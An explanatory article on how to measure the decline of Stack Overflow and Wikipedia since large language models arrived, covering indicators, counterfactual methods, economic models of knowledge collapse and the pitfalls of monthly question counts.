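# Measuring the health of Stack Overflow and Wikipedia since the arrival of large language models

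## What a knowledge commons is and what its health consists of

A knowledge commons is a body of knowledge that many people contribute to and anyone may use. Two of the best known are Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by volunteers, and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Both also supply training data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they once took to these sites. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. Wikipedia's human pageviews (page requests from people, not automated programs) fell by roughly 8% between 2024 and 2025. Whether such figures amount to a decline of the commons, and how much of any decline AI caused, depends on the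 measure and the baseline.

The danger to a knowledge commons is that too few people add to it and keep it up to date. Overuse can strip a shared pasture of grass, but reading an article does not wear it out. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of contributions undersupply. The group, which met at a workshop of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts both a collection and the people who curate and update it as part of the commons.

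Undersupply affects the stock and the flow differently. The stock is the knowledge already accumulated, and the flow is what people add or update in a given period. Stack Overflow's stock stood at more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers in June 2025, and it stays readable even if few new questions arrive. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argues that people who forecast the site's death mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of the knowledge. This is right about the stock, but without additions or updates the stock can become less useful even if it doesn't shrink, because programming languages change and an answer that was correct in 2015 may fail on the current version.

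### How the two sites work

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and is the largest site in the Stack Exchange network, which also hosts question-and-answer sites on mathematics and many other subjects. A user posts a question about a specific programming problem and attaches up to five tags, such as the name of a programming language. Other users post answers, and readers vote questions and answers up or down. Upvotes earn a post's author reputation points, which unlock privileges such as editing other people's posts.

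Experienced users can also vote to close a question they think is a duplicate or outside the site's scope. A closed question can't receive new answers unless users reopen it, which takes three votes on Stack Overflow, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about its own rules. Authors can usually delete their own posts. Moderators can delete any post immediately, according to Meta Stack Exchange. Under the rules Stack Overflow (2009) set out on its blog, three users' votes could also delete a closed question, after which only moderators and users with at least 10,000 reputation points could see it. Public counts also exclude deleted questions.

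The kinds of questions allowed on Stack Overflow have also changed. For years, users closed questions that invited opinions. On 19 February 2026, the company opened an experiment with such questions to everyone (Stack Overflow, 2026), so the questions counted in 2026 may differ in kind from those counted in 2014.

Wikipedia dates from 2001 and has more than 65 million articles in over 340 languages. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and most changes appear immediately. Other volunteers review changes afterwards and may improve them or revert them, which means restoring the earlier version. Much of the work happens outside the articles. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), who studied nearly 25 years of editing on the English edition, distinguish the articles from the talk pages where editors discuss them, the pages where editors write to each other, and the pages that hold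 policies and the arguments about them. On these policy pages, editors argued for years over text from language models before deciding in March 2026 to block it from the English edition. Automated programs called bots make about 15% of all contributions, so measures of human effort have to exclude them.

A typical contribution to Stack Overflow is therefore a new item, while a typical contribution to Wikipedia is a change to an existing article. This means that a fall in questions would not mean the same thing as a fall of the same size in edits.

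Both sites are free to read, and both publish their text under Creative Commons licences that let anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. Both also release bulk copies of their public records, so outsiders can count questions, edits and contributors. Reading is harder for outsiders to study because the record of who requested which page is in the operator's server logs, and researchers mostly depend on the totals the operator chooses to release.

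### Five aspects of health

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to track one aspect of a commons' health. Five aspects matter here, and each needs its own indicator.

| Aspect | On Stack Overflow | On Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | Questions posted per month | New articles per month |
| Upkeep | Edits to existing posts per month | Edits to existing articles per month |
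| People | First-time posters; share of them still active a year later | New editors; active editors per month |
| Use | Human pageviews | Human pageviews |
| Quality of the stock | Votes per post | Expert ratings of a sample of articles |

Traffic, edits and the number of contributors can change at different rates, or even in opposite directions. If a site's human pageviews rose from 10 million to 12 million a month while its monthly contributors fell from 1,000 to 700, traffic alone would make it look healthy. The gap is less stark on the English Wikipedia, where Reeves and colleagues found that monthly article edits had fallen by about 55% from their peak around 2007 and the number of people making them by about 69%. The remaining editors therefore do more each, on average. The edit count alone makes the site's upkeep look more secure than it is, because losing a few hundred people from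 a small and busy core would now mean losing more work than it would have in 2007.

Pageviews can overstate or understate how much people use a knowledge commons. Programs that copy pages in bulk, many of them for AI training, inflate the raw traffic. Noroozian and colleagues cite a report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that such programs cause 65% of its most expensive traffic. The indicator therefore counts only human pageviews, and its accuracy depends on the filter that separates people from programs. Human pageviews were once a fair proxy for use, but a programmer whose coding assistant repeats an answer from Stack Overflow now uses the stock without opening a page.

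Quality is the hardest of the five to track. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used votes to check whether trivial questions had moved to chatbots, leaving a site with fewer but better questions. They counted the votes each post received within five weeks of appearing, so that older posts had no head start. Votes are adequate for that purpose, but they depend on how many people are around to vote as well as on how good the post is. Votes on new posts also don't measure much about whether answers from ten years ago still work.

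### The loop between readers and contributors

Contributors are unpaid, and most of them arrive as readers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes the usual path on Stack Exchange. A newcomer posts a simple question, a stranger answers it, and someone else edits the question to make it clearer. The newcomer returns a week later with a harder question, and some months later answers a beginner's question. On Wikipedia, the path more often starts when a reader notices a mistake and corrects it. Both kinds of contribution stay on the site, where new readers find them through search engines.

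Few Stack Overflow users become regular contributors. In a 2013 study of the site, 75% of users had asked only one question, and 8% had answered more than five. The site has always relied on a small fraction of its many newcomers, so the number of people who join matters.

A chatbot interrupts the loop at the question stage. The person gets an answer, often a good one, and posts nothing, so no volunteer can reply and the next person with the same problem finds no page. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the exchange is private and that only the chatbot's owner can learn from it. A search summary interrupts the loop earlier, at the visit. Someone who reads the answer above the search results has little reason to open the article, and readers who don't open it won't see its mistakes or the edit button.

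How many contributors a site loses when its traffic falls is an open question. Noroozian and colleagues reason that less traffic means fewer visitors and "likely" fewer contributors, which is plausible, but the drop in contributors depends on who has stopped coming. If the missing visitors only wanted a date or a reminder of some syntax, a site could lose many of them and hardly any future contributors. Stack Overflow shows some sign of this pattern. In the company's 2026 survey of developers, 64% of respondents visit less often for simple questions, while some report asking more advanced ones or coming to check what an AI system told them. However, the company has an obvious interest in this interpretation, and newcomers start with simple questions. Neither traffic nor the number of questions can therefore replace a direct count of newcomers and of how many stay.

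### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Stack Overflow had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT existed. Measuring AI's effect on an indicator therefore requires a counterfactual, which is the value the indicator would have had if the AI system had not been released. Researchers can't observe this value, so they estimate it, mostly in one of two ways.

In a hypothetical example, Site A is a forum for programmers and Site B is a similar forum in a country where the new chatbot is blocked.

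| | Questions in launch week | Questions 20 weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Site B | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Questions fell by 30% at A, but they also fell by 10% at B without the chatbot, so something else was reducing questions at both sites. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Here that gives −30% minus −10%, or −20 percentage points. Had A shrunk at B's rate, it would have received 900 questions a week, which is the counterfactual. It received 700, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of 200 questions a week, or 20% of A's starting level and 22% of the counterfactual. Published estimates are often given as a share of the counterfactual because researchers tend to work with logarithms, and subtracting logarithms compares ratios.

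All of this assumes that A would have followed the same trend as B if there had been no chatbot. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether the two sites moved together beforehand. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with a Russian and a Chinese programming forum and two mathematics sites, did this for the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the chatbot, but some effect usually reaches it. Some people in Russia and China, for example, used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Suppose the chatbot caused half of B's loss, or 25 questions. Without the chatbot, B would have shrunk by 5%, so A's counterfactual would be 950 and the true effect would be a loss of 250 questions rather than the reported 200. Such contamination makes the estimated effect too small. If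 the chatbot reduced both groups by the same proportion, the estimate would be zero. Reeves and colleagues use Wikipedia's articles as the comparison group for its talk and policy pages, and they acknowledge that their design therefore cannot show how ChatGPT affected the editing of articles.

An interrupted time series compares site A with its own past instead of with site B. Suppose A had been losing 5 questions a week for two years before the launch. If that trend had continued for another 20 weeks, A would have had 900 questions, but it had 700. The gap of 200 could come from a change in level, where questions drop by 200 in the launch week and then keep falling by 5 a week, or from a change in slope, where there is no sudden drop but the weekly loss rises from 5 to 15. A change in slope is more worrying for the site because the gap keeps widening.

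Researchers use this method when no comparison group exists. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used it for individual programming languages, because the tags on Stack Overflow have no equivalent on the other sites. Reeves and colleagues combine it with a comparison group. Without one, the estimate of the chatbot's effect includes the effects of anything else that happened around the same date. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before Christmas, when fewer people post anyway, and both studies correct for the month of the year.

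The old trend also becomes less reliable the further one extends it. Site A's line falls by 5 questions each week, so it implausibly reaches zero after 200 weeks, which is the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of September 2026.

### The dates that the studies use

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2024:** Google turns on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, by default in the United States.
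- **2025:** Google's AI Overviews spread to Europe.

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on a single day, so researchers who study its release look for comparison groups in countries where it was blocked, or in subjects on which the early model was weak. AI Overviews reached different countries at different times, so researchers can compare readers who had the summaries with readers who did not yet have them. This comparison is harder for Wikipedia, because its editions are divided by language and people read the English one everywhere.

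Many people started using chatbots months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and the chatbots of 2026 are far more capable, so an effect measured over the first six months may be a poor guide to the effect now. The sites have also had upheavals of their own in the same years. By late June 2023, more than 70% of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators had joined a strike over the company's policy on AI-written posts, and the strike lasted until 2 August. A study that covers that summer therefore measures the combined effect of competition from a chatbot and, for some weeks, having few moderators to close or delete posts.

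## What economic models say a decline would mean

A drop in questions harms a knowledge commons only if the missing questions would have added something that nobody else supplies. Economists have modeled when this happens. Their models identify which quantities are worth measuring, but because they are theoretical, they can't show how far Stack Overflow or Wikipedia has declined.

### Why people contribute too little

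*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a programming language handles memory, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as what someone's own program was doing when it crashed, concerns one person's situation and is useless without general knowledge.

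People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something that would help many other developers if she wrote it up on Stack Overflow. She gets the full benefit of the fix but very little of the benefit to other developers. In the model, each person's contribution is too small to change the shared stock of knowledge, so nobody considers that stock when deciding how hard to work. People therefore contribute too little even before AI arrives.

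AI enters as a source of advice about the person's own situation. In the simplest version of the model, her payoff is

U = P(X) × P(Y) − eᵅ/α, where Y = s + be + τ

- X is the stock of general knowledge, meaning how precisely people know the current state of the world.
- Y is how precisely she knows her own situation.
- P is the chance that knowledge of a given precision is good enough for the decision.
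- e is her effort and eᵅ/α is its cost, where α is greater than 1 and sets how fast the cost rises.
- s is what she knows about her situation beforehand, b is what each unit of effort adds, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

More accurate AI raises Y without any effort from her, so she gains less from further effort and puts in less. A larger stock of general knowledge leads her to put in more effort, because it makes what she learns about her own case more useful.

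The next generation inherits the stock

X′ = 1 / (1/(X + cNe) + v)

Here N is the number of people who pool their knowledge, c is what a unit of effort adds to the pool, and v is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old answers obsolete. If v is 0.1, the stock is 5 and people contribute another 5, the total of 10 shrinks back to 5 as the world changes, so the stock holds steady. If AI halved contributions to 2.5 and they stayed there, the stock would settle at about 3.9. In the model, contributions fall further because a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding.

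### When the stock collapses

Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the return on an extra unit of it falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If it is above 4, the stock keeps shrinking towards zero once it is small enough.

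The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when little knowledge is left. Halving a very small stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. People respond by halving their effort if the elasticity is 2, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, but they cut it to an eighth if the elasticity is 6, which is too little. The exact threshold depends on how much the public contribution falls when private effort falls. If halving effort reduced the contribution by less than half, collapse would require an elasticity higher than 4.

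When the elasticity is above the threshold, a society keeps its stock of general knowledge only if it starts with enough. More accurate AI raises that minimum, and past a certain accuracy every society eventually loses all of its stock. A small improvement in AI can therefore turn a partial long-run loss into a total one. The AI's advice stays just as accurate, but people no longer have the general knowledge to use it.

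Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity, which is one of the main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to differ widely between fields. Doctors and lawyers, they argue, keep up their training because of licences and liability, while people who make an effort only as a means to an end may quickly stop. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a response to the model, also objects that it assumes people are identical and generations don't overlap.

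Both objections apply to volunteer sites. People who ask questions on Stack Overflow mostly want a solution, which a chatbot can provide. People who answer have other motives, so their effort may respond less, or at least differently, and a single elasticity can't describe both groups.

This elasticity is also harder to measure than the critics' definition suggests. Kallel and El Louadi define it as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, but the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its return. Comparing the estimated fall in posting after ChatGPT's release with 4 therefore can't show whether Stack Overflow is at risk of collapse.

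### Repeated and new questions

Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, models a question-and-answer site directly. Some problems are routine, and solving them again adds nothing to the archive. Others are new, and their solutions do add to it. A person first tries to solve a problem privately, with a search engine, a colleague or AI. If that fails, she posts it, provided that the chance of an answer is worth the trouble. Volunteers can each take on one question per period, but they stay away if their own work is more rewarding. The archive then changes according to

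K′ = (1 − λ)K + h, where h = Δ(1 − π)(qσ + ηa)

- K is the archive now and K′ is the archive one period later.
- λ is the share of the archive that goes out of date or becomes hard to find in each period.
- h is the new public knowledge per problem that arises.
- Δ is the knowledge that one solved new problem adds.
- π is the share of problems that are routine, so 1 − π is the share that are new.
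- q is the share of new problems that people post, and σ is the chance that a posted question gets an answer.
- a is the share of new problems that people solve privately with AI, and η is the share of those solutions that they make public.

In an invented example, members of a small forum have 100 questions a year: 70 repeat old ones and 30 are new. Before AI, they post all 100. Volunteers answer 80% of the posts, and each answered new question adds one unit of knowledge. Nobody publishes what a chatbot told them.

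| | Repeats posted | New questions posted | Total posted | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | 30 | 100 | 24 |
| AI absorbs 60 repeats | 10 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| AI absorbs 40 repeats and 20 new questions | 30 | 10 | 40 | 8 |

The number of questions falls by 60% in both cases, but the forum produces as much new knowledge as before in the first and only a third as much in the second. Which case is closer to Stack Overflow's is an empirical question, and *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) is one attempt to find out what kind of knowledge disappears first. The first case becomes less safe to assume as chatbots get better at unfamiliar problems.

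The loss would show up very late in the size of the archive. If 5% of the forum's archive goes out of date each year, 24 new units a year sustain an archive of 480. With only 8 new units a year, the archive eventually shrinks to 160, but it loses just 16 units, or about 3%, in the first year and takes almost 14 years to fall to 320, the halfway point.

Even the first case is harmless only if the volunteers stay. AI also helps them with their own work, so they give up more when they spend an hour answering strangers. If enough of them left that the share of questions answered fell from 80% to 40%, the forum would produce 12 units of new knowledge instead of 24, even though it still received every new question.

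Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In Gans's model, an AI system trained on people's contributions can produce similar ones, which gives people more reason to make contributions that take more work, and overall quality rises. Sun accepts that having fewer routine questions can make a site more attractive to answerers, but adds that they may leave anyway, and that either effect can be larger.

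Sun's model also offers a way to test whether a site is losing volunteers as well as questions. If there are more questions than volunteers can handle and AI only reduces the number of questions, volunteers can give each remaining one more attention, so the share with an answer should rise or at least hold steady. If the number of questions and the share with an answer both fall, volunteers must be leaving too. Sun knew of no study that had established this second pattern. Tests on public data also have to account for deletions, because removing unanswered questions raises the share even if volunteers don't answer any more of them.

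In this model, a large archive makes questions easier to answer but also improves the AI tools that draw volunteers away. In Sun's numerical illustration, the archive settles at 2.64 units without AI and 1.55 with it, a loss of 41%. The archive can't sustain itself below about 0.15 units in either case, so AI brings the site closer to a threshold that already existed. Sun chose the numbers to show that the mechanism can work, so the 41% is not a forecast for any real site.

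The model predicts more harm on sites with many routine questions, such as Stack Overflow, than on a site for research mathematics, partly because it assumes that volunteers spend the time AI saves them on their own work. They could instead spend it answering harder questions. Kallel and El Louadi list a widespread shift of this kind as one finding that would refute the erosion argument.

### Whether AI could replenish the commons

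In the basic version of the Acemoglu model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption. They point to AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are now available to all biologists. AI could also make human effort more productive, for example by helping a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation. They therefore add a term γA to the equation for the stock of general knowledge, where A is the AI's output and γ is the rate at which it becomes general knowledge. If γ is large enough, better AI increases the stock.

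The original paper answers part of this objection. One extension lets AI improve the pooling of what people know. As long as pooling doesn't improve too quickly with AI accuracy, the stock of general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI becomes extremely accurate. In another extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every generation, so the stock can't collapse completely, but more accurate personal advice still shrinks it.

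That second result assumes that the AI's own contribution stays fixed while its advice improves. The same technical progress probably raises both, in which case the stock could grow or shrink. The outcome therefore depends on the size of AI's contribution, as Kallel and El Louadi say, but they are wrong to suggest that the paper treats that contribution only as zero.

The size of a decline's effect will differ between subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create new knowledge most readily where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Much of programming comes close, since a developer can run the code and see whether it works. A Wikipedia article on the history of a village is different, because somebody has to find the records first.

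Better pooling does not always help either. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn, but that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

New knowledge also has to reach the commons, but solutions from private chats usually go unpublished. Sun proposes that AI systems prompt users to publish them when a search finds no existing answer. In the second case of the forum example, AI solved 20 new questions. If users published half of those solutions, new knowledge would rise from 8 units to 18, and publishing 80% would restore the original 24.

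This would not bring back volunteers who had left, and Sun warns that unfiltered AI output could lower the quality of the archive. The English Wikipedia also blocks text from language models, which rules out the most direct way AI could add to it.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) proposes instead that an AI company rank its users' questions by how much its model would learn from the answers and post the top ones on a forum. That could restore the supply of new questions, but the forum would still need people to answer them. The questions most useful for training a model may also differ from those most useful to the forum's readers.

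Some of the missing contributions may still exist in private. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* describes people's efforts as flowing into data pools that companies control. Kallel and El Louadi likewise warn that one can't tell from a fall in public posts whether knowledge disappeared or moved. The difference matters for society as a whole, but not for a commons that anyone may use, because a solution in a company's chat logs is still missing from it.

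Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objections are less relevant to the two sites. They note that people also feared writing and printing would weaken the mind, though they concede that AI differs because it can replace reasoning. They argue that the model can't account for new skills that AI may create. They also doubt that governments could carry out one of its remedies, deliberately making AI advice less accurate. They may well be right, but the difficulty of that remedy doesn't reduce the problem it was meant to address.

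### What common counts miss

A monthly total of questions counts repeated questions and new problems equally. To separate them, Sun suggests having experts classify a sample of questions. An easier proxy is the share of answers that people often view or link to from other questions, since heavy reuse suggests that a site deals mostly with common problems. Kallel and El Louadi propose a dashboard that includes the novelty of public problem-solving. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models human and AI additions as separate inflows. Measuring them separately matters because growth in AI additions can hide a fall in human ones.

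Counts of new questions and total pages don't measure updating. Suppose the forum still gains 24 units a year from new contributions, but fewer people correct old answers, so 8% of the archive goes out of date each year instead of 5%. The archive then shrinks from 480 units to 300. Updating matters even more on Wikipedia, where upkeep is most of the work. AI doesn't remove the need for it. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), a model of users who choose between a chatbot and a forum, the chatbot gradually becomes less useful as things change after its training, such as when new Python packages appear.

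The models leave out newcomers, as do the usual totals. Sun assumes a fixed population and gives repeated questions no value beyond the help they bring the person who asks. In practice, a repeated question may be a future volunteer's first post. Suppose a forum has 20 regular answerers and loses 10% of them a year, but stays at 20 because two of the 70 people who ask a repeated question each year become regulars. If AI absorbs 60 of those questions and recruitment falls in proportion, only 13 answerers remain after five years. The supposedly harmless loss of repeated questions would then harm the forum, but only after a delay.

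Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, describes the same delay in professions. When firms replace entry-level jobs with AI, existing experts keep working competently, so the supply of expertise looks stable even though few people are training to replace them. Lovett expects this problem only where AI takes over the tasks beginners learn from and beginners can't easily learn elsewhere. Stack Overflow plainly meets the first condition, but the second is less certain because programmers can learn from courses, colleagues or the chatbot itself. However, learning to program elsewhere doesn't teach people the habit of answering strangers' questions, so a site needs to track how many newcomers go on to contribute.

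## Counting questions on Stack Overflow

Monthly question totals go back to 2008 and anyone can reproduce them, which gives them an advantage over better measures of a commons' health. Most claims that Stack Overflow is dying are based on a single chart of these totals.

### The query behind the chart

The chart comes from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a website where anyone can search a copy of the network's public records by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The Posts table has a row for each question and answer, including a number for the type of post. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the query counts the posts of type 1, which are questions, by month. When Daniel Lockyer, a developer, shared the chart on 7 August 2026, it covered 218 months. The first was July 2008, when the site was in private testing and received four questions.

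Stack Exchange also releases counts through an API, an interface for other programs. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's blog post, uses the API to count the questions asked in each of 216 months. Its count for March 2014 is 207,189, within 20 of two counts that other people took from the Explorer. This agreement makes an error in the query unlikely, but it isn't independent confirmation because the API and the Explorer use the same records.

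### Eighteen years of questions

PPC Land gives these annual totals, as they stood in early August 2026:

| Year | Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% over two years |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% over two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

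Stack Overflow gained 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026. KIberblick counts 109,120 questions for November 2022, 1,019 for August 2026 and 969 for September. October had 808 by the 24th, when the figures end, a pace that would give about 1,040 for the full month. The monthly count may have levelled off near 1,000, but three months are too few to tell.

Writers disagree about when the decline began because they look at different features of the series. March 2014 was the busiest month, but the annual total stayed above two million until 2017. The blog post with the API counts dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when questions were down 14.2% from a year earlier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) points to June 2020, when the number of questions began to fall faster after a jump during the first pandemic lockdowns.

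Stack Overflow's annual question count fell by a larger percentage each year from 2023 to 2025. The line still seems to flatten on an ordinary chart because the absolute declines shrank, from about 548,000 questions in 2023 to 390,000 in 2024 and 290,000 in 2025.

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had almost halved before ChatGPT appeared, and nearly all the remaining questions disappeared afterwards. People who blame the site's own culture point to the earlier decline, while those who blame AI point to the later one. The share of the total fall that came before ChatGPT depends on how one measures the fall.

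| | March 2014 to November 2022 | November 2022 to September 2026 | Share before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 104 months | 46 months | |
| Fall in monthly questions | 98,049 | 108,151 | 48% |
| Count divided by | 1.9 | 113 | |
| Natural logarithm of that factor | 0.64 | 4.72 | 12% |

Monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,169 to 969, a drop of 206,200. By November 2022, the count had already fallen by 98,049, or 48% of the total drop.

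A logarithmic scale measures proportional change, so a fall from 200,000 to 100,000 counts as much as a fall from 2,000 to 1,000. The count fell by a factor of 1.9 in the first period, or just under one halving in almost nine years. It fell by a factor of 113 in the second, or nearly seven halvings in less than four years. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.64 and 4.72, so the first period accounts for 12% of the total fall on this scale.

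The 48% is the right measure of how many of the missing monthly questions had gone before ChatGPT. It is a poor guide to whether anything changed in 2022, because it hardly depends on what happened afterwards. If Stack Overflow had received no questions in September 2026, the share would still be 47%. The logarithmic share shows a change of pace better, but it is too sensitive when the count is close to zero. A further drop from 969 questions to 100 would cut the logarithmic share from 12% to 8%, although that is a loss of fewer than 900 questions a month.

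Neither percentage measures how much of the decline AI caused. That requires an estimate of how many questions the site would have received without AI, and extending the earlier trend gives a rough one. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025. It received 108,981, which is 87% fewer.

The 2020 total was unusually high because of the pandemic, which makes the trend from that year steep. Starting from 2018 instead gives a slower decline and about 1,036,000 questions in 2025. If the site had lost the same number of questions each year since 2020, rather than the same percentage, it would have received about 558,000 in 2025. The three counterfactuals differ by almost a factor of two, but the actual total is between 80% and 89% below each of them. A continuation of the old decline therefore can't account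 for most of the fall since 2022. The shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022, so it doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT alone.

### Why one month has several counts

The Explorer holds only questions that still exist, so a month's count can change years later. Three snapshots from 2026 show the size of these changes. The middle column comes from *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

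| Month counted | PPC Land, early August | Huxiu, mid-August | KIberblick, 24 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | about 207,000 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,935 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 3,312 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,072 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,304 | 1,175 |

Many Stack Overflow questions are deleted soon after someone posts them, rather than at a steady rate. July 2026 lost about 10% of its questions in roughly a week, while March 2014 lost 35 of its 207,204 in two and a half months. PPC Land and KIberblick both reason that the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the chart shows, because older months have had longer to lose questions to deletion. That would follow if the deletion rate were steady.

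Stack Overflow may well have deleted a larger share of its recent questions than of its 2014 questions, which matters when comparing question counts from the two periods. In December 2025, the site's staff wrote on its discussion forum that 40–50% of incoming questions ended up closed each month, and closing is often the first step towards deletion.

The bias is too small to matter for the long-run fall, whichever direction it runs. If half of the questions from March 2014 were gone and none from September 2026, the fall would be 99.8% instead of 99.5%. If half were gone from September 2026 and none from March 2014, it would be 99.1%.

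Deletion affects comparisons between recent months much more. As counted in early August, July's total was 34% above June's, the first sizeable monthly rise since September 2025. PPC Land warned that this might be an artefact of the data. By 24 October, July's total was 31% below June's.

Part of that reversal came from a rise in June's count, which deletion can't explain. The counts for December 2025 are stranger. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a blog written by an AI system, cites a January report that counted 3,862 questions for December. Deletion could explain the drop to 3,314 by August, but by late October the count had risen to 4,166. Restoring every question deleted since January would only have brought the count back to 3,862, so at least 304 of the questions counted in October were either already deleted at the time of the January count or outside the query's definition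 of a question.

A change in classification could have had this effect. Late in 2025, the company began letting some users post opinion-based questions. In mid-December, after about two months, its staff had counted more than 1,600 of them, or about 800 a month. If the database first stored these posts under another type number and the company later changed them to type 1, December's count would have risen by roughly 800. It rose by 854 between the August and October snapshots.

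The size fits this explanation well, but the rest of the pattern doesn't. Everyone could post such questions by July 2026, yet July's count fell. A mass restoration of deleted questions is another possible explanation. KIberblick notes only that the figures vary with the date of the query, and the cause remains unresolved.

The revisions also change the headline figures. The number of questions in December 2025 was down 78% from a year earlier according to the January report, 81.5% according to PPC Land and 77% according to KIberblick's counts. Any figure for a recent month should therefore include the date of its data snapshot.

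Treating unfinished months as complete has caused larger errors. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300. The last point on the chart covered only the first days of January, and PPC Land counted 2,910 for the full month. PPC Land made a different mistake. It had described the monthly volume in January as under 50,000, and in August it reported a further thirtyfold fall in seven months, but by its own figures the count fell from 3,314 in December to 1,442 in July, a factor of 2.3.

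Errors also come from counting things other than questions. The Posts table contains answers too, which outnumber questions by about three to two, so a query that doesn't filter by type returns about two and a half times as many rows as there are questions. In *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found a 38% decrease in interactions through comments, the short remarks that users leave under a post on Stack Overflow. That figure depends on how many people reply as well as how many ask, so it isn't comparable with a fall in questions.

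### Changes to the site and its rules

The number of questions on Stack Overflow depends partly on which questions the site accepts and keeps, and the company and its volunteers have changed that repeatedly. PPC Land nevertheless calls the count "an unusually clean instrument" because it measures one decision, whether to ask in a public forum or in a chat window. Poleg, whose dashboard *Questions Humans Still Ask* tracks the monthly count, treats the 2023 moderators' strike and the changes in AI policy as structural breaks, and warns against attributing everything since 2022 to generative AI.

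The earliest of these changes came in 2014, when, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, moderation became more efficient, so users closed more questions, closed them faster and removed "low quality" ones more effectively. This could have lowered the count in two ways. People may have stopped asking after having a question closed, which would be a real decline. Deleted questions also dropped out of the data, which is an instrument change, meaning a change in how something is counted. The public count doesn't show how much each contributed.

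PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users in which 49% met at least one deterrent, such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The company admitted the problem in April 2018, when its vice president Jay Hanlon wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes how developers also began moving to Discord and Telegram groups around 2020, where asking questions was more relaxed.

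But moderation alone can't explain the fall after 2022. The site had been strict for eight years and still received 1.3 million questions in 2022. Commenters quoted by Hermes say that other Stack Exchange sites show the same decline, although their communities moderate differently. This is only suggestive, because those sites share an owner and software with Stack Overflow. Moderation and chatbots probably also reinforced each other. If someone switched to a chatbot to avoid being told off, both contributed to the loss, so the total can't be divided precisely between them.

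Another explanation, from some Slashdot readers, is that most questions that meet the site's standards already have an answer. This could well explain part of the slow decline before 2022. It is a much less plausible explanation for a 113-fold fall in under four years, since new languages and new versions of old ones keep producing new problems.

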